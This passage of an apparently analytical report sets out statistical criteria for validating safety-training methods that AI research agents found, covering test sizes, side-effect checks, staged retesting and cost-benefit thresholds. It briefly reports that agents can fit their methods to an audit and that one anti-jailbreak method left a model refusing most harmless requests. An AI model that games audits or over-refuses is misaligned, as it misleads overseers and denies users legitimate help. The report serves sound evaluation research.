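This criterion is the most expensive to meet, but it adds only one training run, because the developer was going to train the model without the method anyway. The developer can first run a small version of the whole process, like the tests under full-scale constraints that List recommends. If the gain disappears in that test, it will probably not survive the full process. If it persists, the developer still needs the longer test, because a short run gives the model fewer chances to drift.

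### How many questions?

A test needs enough questions to detect the smallest gain that the developer would care about. Evan Miller gives a general formula for this. When two models answer separate sets of questions, each marked right or wrong, it comes to roughly

n = 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

questions per model, where p is the accuracy and d is the smallest gain worth detecting. The 16 comes from allowing a 5% chance of a false positive and requiring an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of size d. For this, d has to be about 2.8 times the standard error of the difference (1.96 + 0.84), and 2 × 2.8² is about 16.

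At 70% accuracy, p × (1 − p) is 0.21, so detecting a gain of 0.5 percentage points, the improvement on Claude Sonnet 4, takes 16 × 0.21 / 0.005², or about 134,000 questions per model. Detecting a three-point gain takes about 3,700. With half as many questions, either gain would equal twice its standard error, but the test would miss a real gain of that size about half the time.

Fewer questions are needed if both models answer the same ones. Questions that both models get right or both get wrong add nothing to the difference between their scores, so the noise comes from the questions on which they disagree. Two models with 70% accuracy would disagree on 42% of questions if their successes were unrelated. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), Sida Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of the difference is usually close to p × (1 − p), where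 p is accuracy. At 70% accuracy, this means the models disagree on about 21% of questions, which halves the number needed. Two versions of the same model may disagree even less often.

| Smallest gain worth detecting | Separate questions (per model) | Same questions, typical pair | Same questions, 10% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 134,000 | 67,000 | 32,000 |
| 1 point | 34,000 | 17,000 | 8,000 |
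| 3 points | 3,700 | 1,900 | 890 |
| 5 points | 1,300 | 670 | 320 |

Averaging several answers to each question also helps, because a model often answers the same question differently on different attempts. In Miller's example with 198 questions, averaging ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Asking about 610 questions once each would give the same precision with far fewer answers, so repetition is most useful when questions are scarce. A developer can also average scores over checkpoints saved during training. In one of Wang's examples, two training runs differed by 1.7 standard errors on 500 programming tasks, and by 3.5 after averaging over five consecutive checkpoints.

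A test is less precise when its questions are related. Miller found that the true standard error on one reading test was about three times the estimate that treats questions as independent, because many questions shared a passage. A test like that needs about nine times as many questions to be as precise as one with independent questions. Safety audits have the same problem if many conversations come from the same few scenarios.

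Adding test questions doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. If true scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of s, then even with unlimited questions, a developer needs roughly 16 × s² / d² runs with the method and as many without it to detect a gain of d. If s is one point, detecting a three-point gain takes about two runs of each kind, and detecting a half-point gain takes 64. No developer will put a frontier model through production training 128 times for that. It is more practical to estimate s on smaller models and look for methods with larger effects.

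Rare failures also need large tests because few conversations contain them. It takes about 47,000 conversations per model to show that a method halves a failure rate of one conversation in a thousand. An audit of 548 conversations, the size that Chen and colleagues used on their larger open models, would contain such a failure about half the time or less. Wang's findings come entirely from tests with right and wrong answers, so shared questions may reduce the required test size by a different amount when a judge model rates behaviour.

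### Ruling out a loss

Side-effect checks should require evidence that a method does little harm. Chen and colleagues' capability check rejected a method only when the data clearly showed a loss, so smaller tests were easier to pass. A developer could instead accept a method only when the data rule out a loss larger than a fixed margin. Medical researchers call this a non-inferiority test.

Suppose the developer will tolerate a loss of up to two points in instruction-following. If it tests models trained with and without the method on the same 200 questions, and accuracy is 70%, the 95% interval for the difference extends about 6.4 points in each direction. A method that doesn't change accuracy would typically get an interval from −6.4 to 6.4, which is too wide to rule out a two-point loss. With about 4,200 questions, the test would have an 80% chance of ruling out a two-point loss for such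 a method. The developer needs a test of this size for every ability that matters, including programming.

The check on refusing harmless requests is especially important. When Chen and colleagues gave agents a single jailbreak benchmark, the methods that failed this check closed far more headroom than those that passed (80.1% versus 28.6% on HarmBench, and 95.2% versus 43.1% on StrongREJECT). One of the failing methods left the model answering only 6% of harmless requests, far below the 58% minimum.

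### From cheap tests to expensive ones

Running every test on every method would waste a lot of compute, so the tests that use the least should come first. The order and stopping rule below are this report's own proposal, though Lion's developers and Amazon's engineers also retested early choices at larger scale before keeping them.

1. Review the code and count the trials behind the winning score. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid human researchers, a day of this costs $1,200. Stop if the gain depends on leaked answers or repeated scoring.
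2. Retrain the small model with three new seeds, then score it on new questions and a different benchmark. Each run takes between 30 minutes and two hours.
3. Measure the method's support factors on the production model. This takes a few thousand answers and no training. Stop if an essential condition is missing, unless someone finds a better way to meet it.
4. Train two larger models, at least one of them from another family, and look at the trend.
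5. Add the method to the production recipe on an early checkpoint, compare it with the recipe alone, and check for side effects.
6. Take both versions through the later stages of training, then run the final test.

At each step that measures a gain, the developer should drop the method if the whole 95% interval lies below the smallest gain worth having, and otherwise advance it to the next step. Only the final test has to show a statistically significant gain.

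This rule keeps more good methods than requiring a significant result at every step would. Suppose a method's true gain is exactly the smallest worth having. It has a 97.5% chance of passing each of the three earlier steps that measure a gain and an 80% chance of passing the final test, so it passes all four about 74% of the time. If every step required a significant result, with the same 80% chance of success, it would pass all four only 41% of the time. The rule still removes most useless methods. Under it, a step with enough data for an 80% chance of detecting the smallest worthwhile gain also has an 80% chance of dropping a method with no effect.

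A crash shouldn't count as a failed test. The developer should fix the bug, record the change and run the step again. Chandran and colleagues suggest matching the precautions to the cost of an experiment. Some of their experiments cost hundreds of dollars each, which justified having a second agent check the code first. Others cost a few dollars, so the team could let a run fail and undo the change.

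### How the two studies score

The table applies the criteria to the April 2026 study by Wen and colleagues, including the trial on Claude Sonnet 4, and to the August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues.

| Criterion | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unused final test, analysis fixed | Partly met: mathematics and code played no part in the search, but researchers tuned settings there | Partly met: Petri was unused in the small-model searches, but the paper reports no fixed analysis |
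| Several datasets and model families | Unmet: one task and one pair of models | Partly met: several benchmarks, but one model per failure |
| Three or more sizes | Unmet: the only larger model also had different data | Partly met: two sizes per failure |
| Mechanism measured on the target first | Partly met: researchers found weak margins, but don't say whether they looked before training | Partly met: agents explained each method in advance, but no one reports measuring its conditions on the larger models |
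| Tuned production baseline | Unreported: the half-point gain has no described baseline | Unmet: no one added a method to the full production recipe |
| Retest after later training | Unreported | Unmet |
| Side effects, with detectable loss stated | Unreported | Partly met: the check could miss losses of 11 to 13 points, and didn't cover programming |
| Enough data | Unreported: neither the test size nor the noise floor | Partly met: enough for large gains only |

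The August study is much stronger evidence, but neither study justifies adopting a method yet. Chen and colleagues' benchmarks averaged about 200 examples. At 70% accuracy, that is enough to detect a gain of about nine points when both models answer the same questions. A benchmark with 25 examples, the minimum they allowed, could reliably detect only gains of about 26 points or more. Tests of this size suit a search on weak models, where gains are large, but are much too small to measure what a method adds to a recipe that already works well.

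In April, measuring the preference margins first would probably have saved the production trial. The most useful next experiment is to add one of the August methods to a full production recipe and continue training, because this would address the two criteria the study did not meet at all.

### Letting agents search on the production model

The main alternative is to skip the small model and let agents search on the production model itself, as Claude Sonnet 5 did with an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. This removes the gap between models, so researchers don't need to check whether the larger model meets a method's conditions. A method that depends on something the model lacks will score badly and be discarded.

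Errors from selection and measurement remain. By luck alone, the best of 50 useless methods will still score about 2.2 standard errors too high on average, compared with 2.6 for the best of 150, so a shorter search barely reduces the winner's curse. Agents can also fit their methods to the audit, and later training can undo the result. The developer would therefore need an unused final test, a comparison with the production recipe and a retest at the end of training.

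Each attempt also takes more compute on a larger model. In Chen and colleagues' week-long searches on open models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, twelve agents had eight GPUs each. That is about 16,000 GPU-hours per search, or 47 per scored submission on the smaller model and 71 on the larger. The searches on models with 2 to 7 billion parameters used about 1.6 GPU-hours per scored method, not counting the scoring. A frontier model would need far more, and even a few dozen attempts may be impractical for failures that appear only over days of work.

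Better stopping rules could reduce the compute these searches use. The search on the 72-billion-parameter model found its best method by the third day, and the next 112 submissions did not improve on it. Stopping both searches after three days would have saved more than half the compute. The best score on that model would have been the same, but on the 32-billion-parameter model it would have been 18.25 instead of 21.61. Chandran and colleagues used a gentler rule on their expensive system, which gave the agents a new direction if five experiments in a row brought less than an 8% improvement. A window of three experiments reacted to noise, and a window of eight wasted too much compute.

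A developer could combine the approaches by searching widely on small models and then giving agents a few different winning methods to improve on the production model. This head start may not last. Chen and colleagues started 30 searches from human researchers' ideas and 30 without them, and both groups reached similar scores. On jailbreaks, even teams that began with five different ideas lost their extra variety within about 20 methods. But unlike those ideas, which came without test results, the winners of a small-model search would come with evidence about which parts work.

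Searching on the target is therefore most attractive when an audit takes hours rather than weeks and the developer can make at least a few dozen attempts. It replaces the tests on increasingly large models, but the tests that come after those are still needed.

### Would strict criteria slow down safety work?

Every test delays a method that might already be making models safer. If most agent-found methods are harmless and some are very good, a developer who insists on all eight criteria could lose more from waiting than from an occasional mistake.

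Whether that is true depends on the costs of the two possible errors. A false rejection loses the benefit B that a working method would have brought. A false acceptance brings some harm C, such as wasted training, a less useful model or a safeguard that someone removed because the new method seemed to replace it. If P is the probability that the method works, adopting it is worthwhile when P × B is greater than (1 − P) × C, or

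P > C / (B + C)

If the harm from failure is a ninth of the benefit from success, a 10% chance of success is enough to justify using a method. If the harm is four times the benefit, the developer should be more than 80% sure that the method will work. Strict criteria therefore make sense for methods that could do serious damage, but not for every small addition to the training data.

A good final test can provide that confidence. Suppose 30% of the methods that reach it actually work, and that 80% of those pass, compared with only 2.5% of the useless ones. A method that passes then has a 93% chance of working. If only 10% of the methods work, that chance is 78%, just short of the 80% threshold, and a second independent test would be worth running.

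The same calculation should include the benefit lost to delay. For example, a method might have an even chance of working, and a failure might do as much harm as ten weeks of the method's benefit would do good. A two-week test would then lose one week of benefit on average, but an accurate test would avoid harm equal to five weeks of benefit. Deploying without the test would be better if a bad method would do less harm than the loss of two weeks of a working method's benefit. That could be the case for a simple, reversible fix to a prompt-injection attack that criminals are already using.

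False rejections are also easier to reverse, if someone keeps track of them. Wen and colleagues point out that agents record their failed attempts by default, so a developer can retest promising ones when the next model arrives. A false acceptance is harder to reverse once other teams have built on the method, and harder still if it contributed to a decision to release a dangerous model.

A developer can also use a method before relying on it. If a small dataset has passed the side-effect checks and is easy to remove, the developer could add it to the next training run while the slower tests continue. But until the dataset passes the final test, the developer shouldn't weaken any other safeguard because of it or count its expected benefit as evidence that the model is safe to release.
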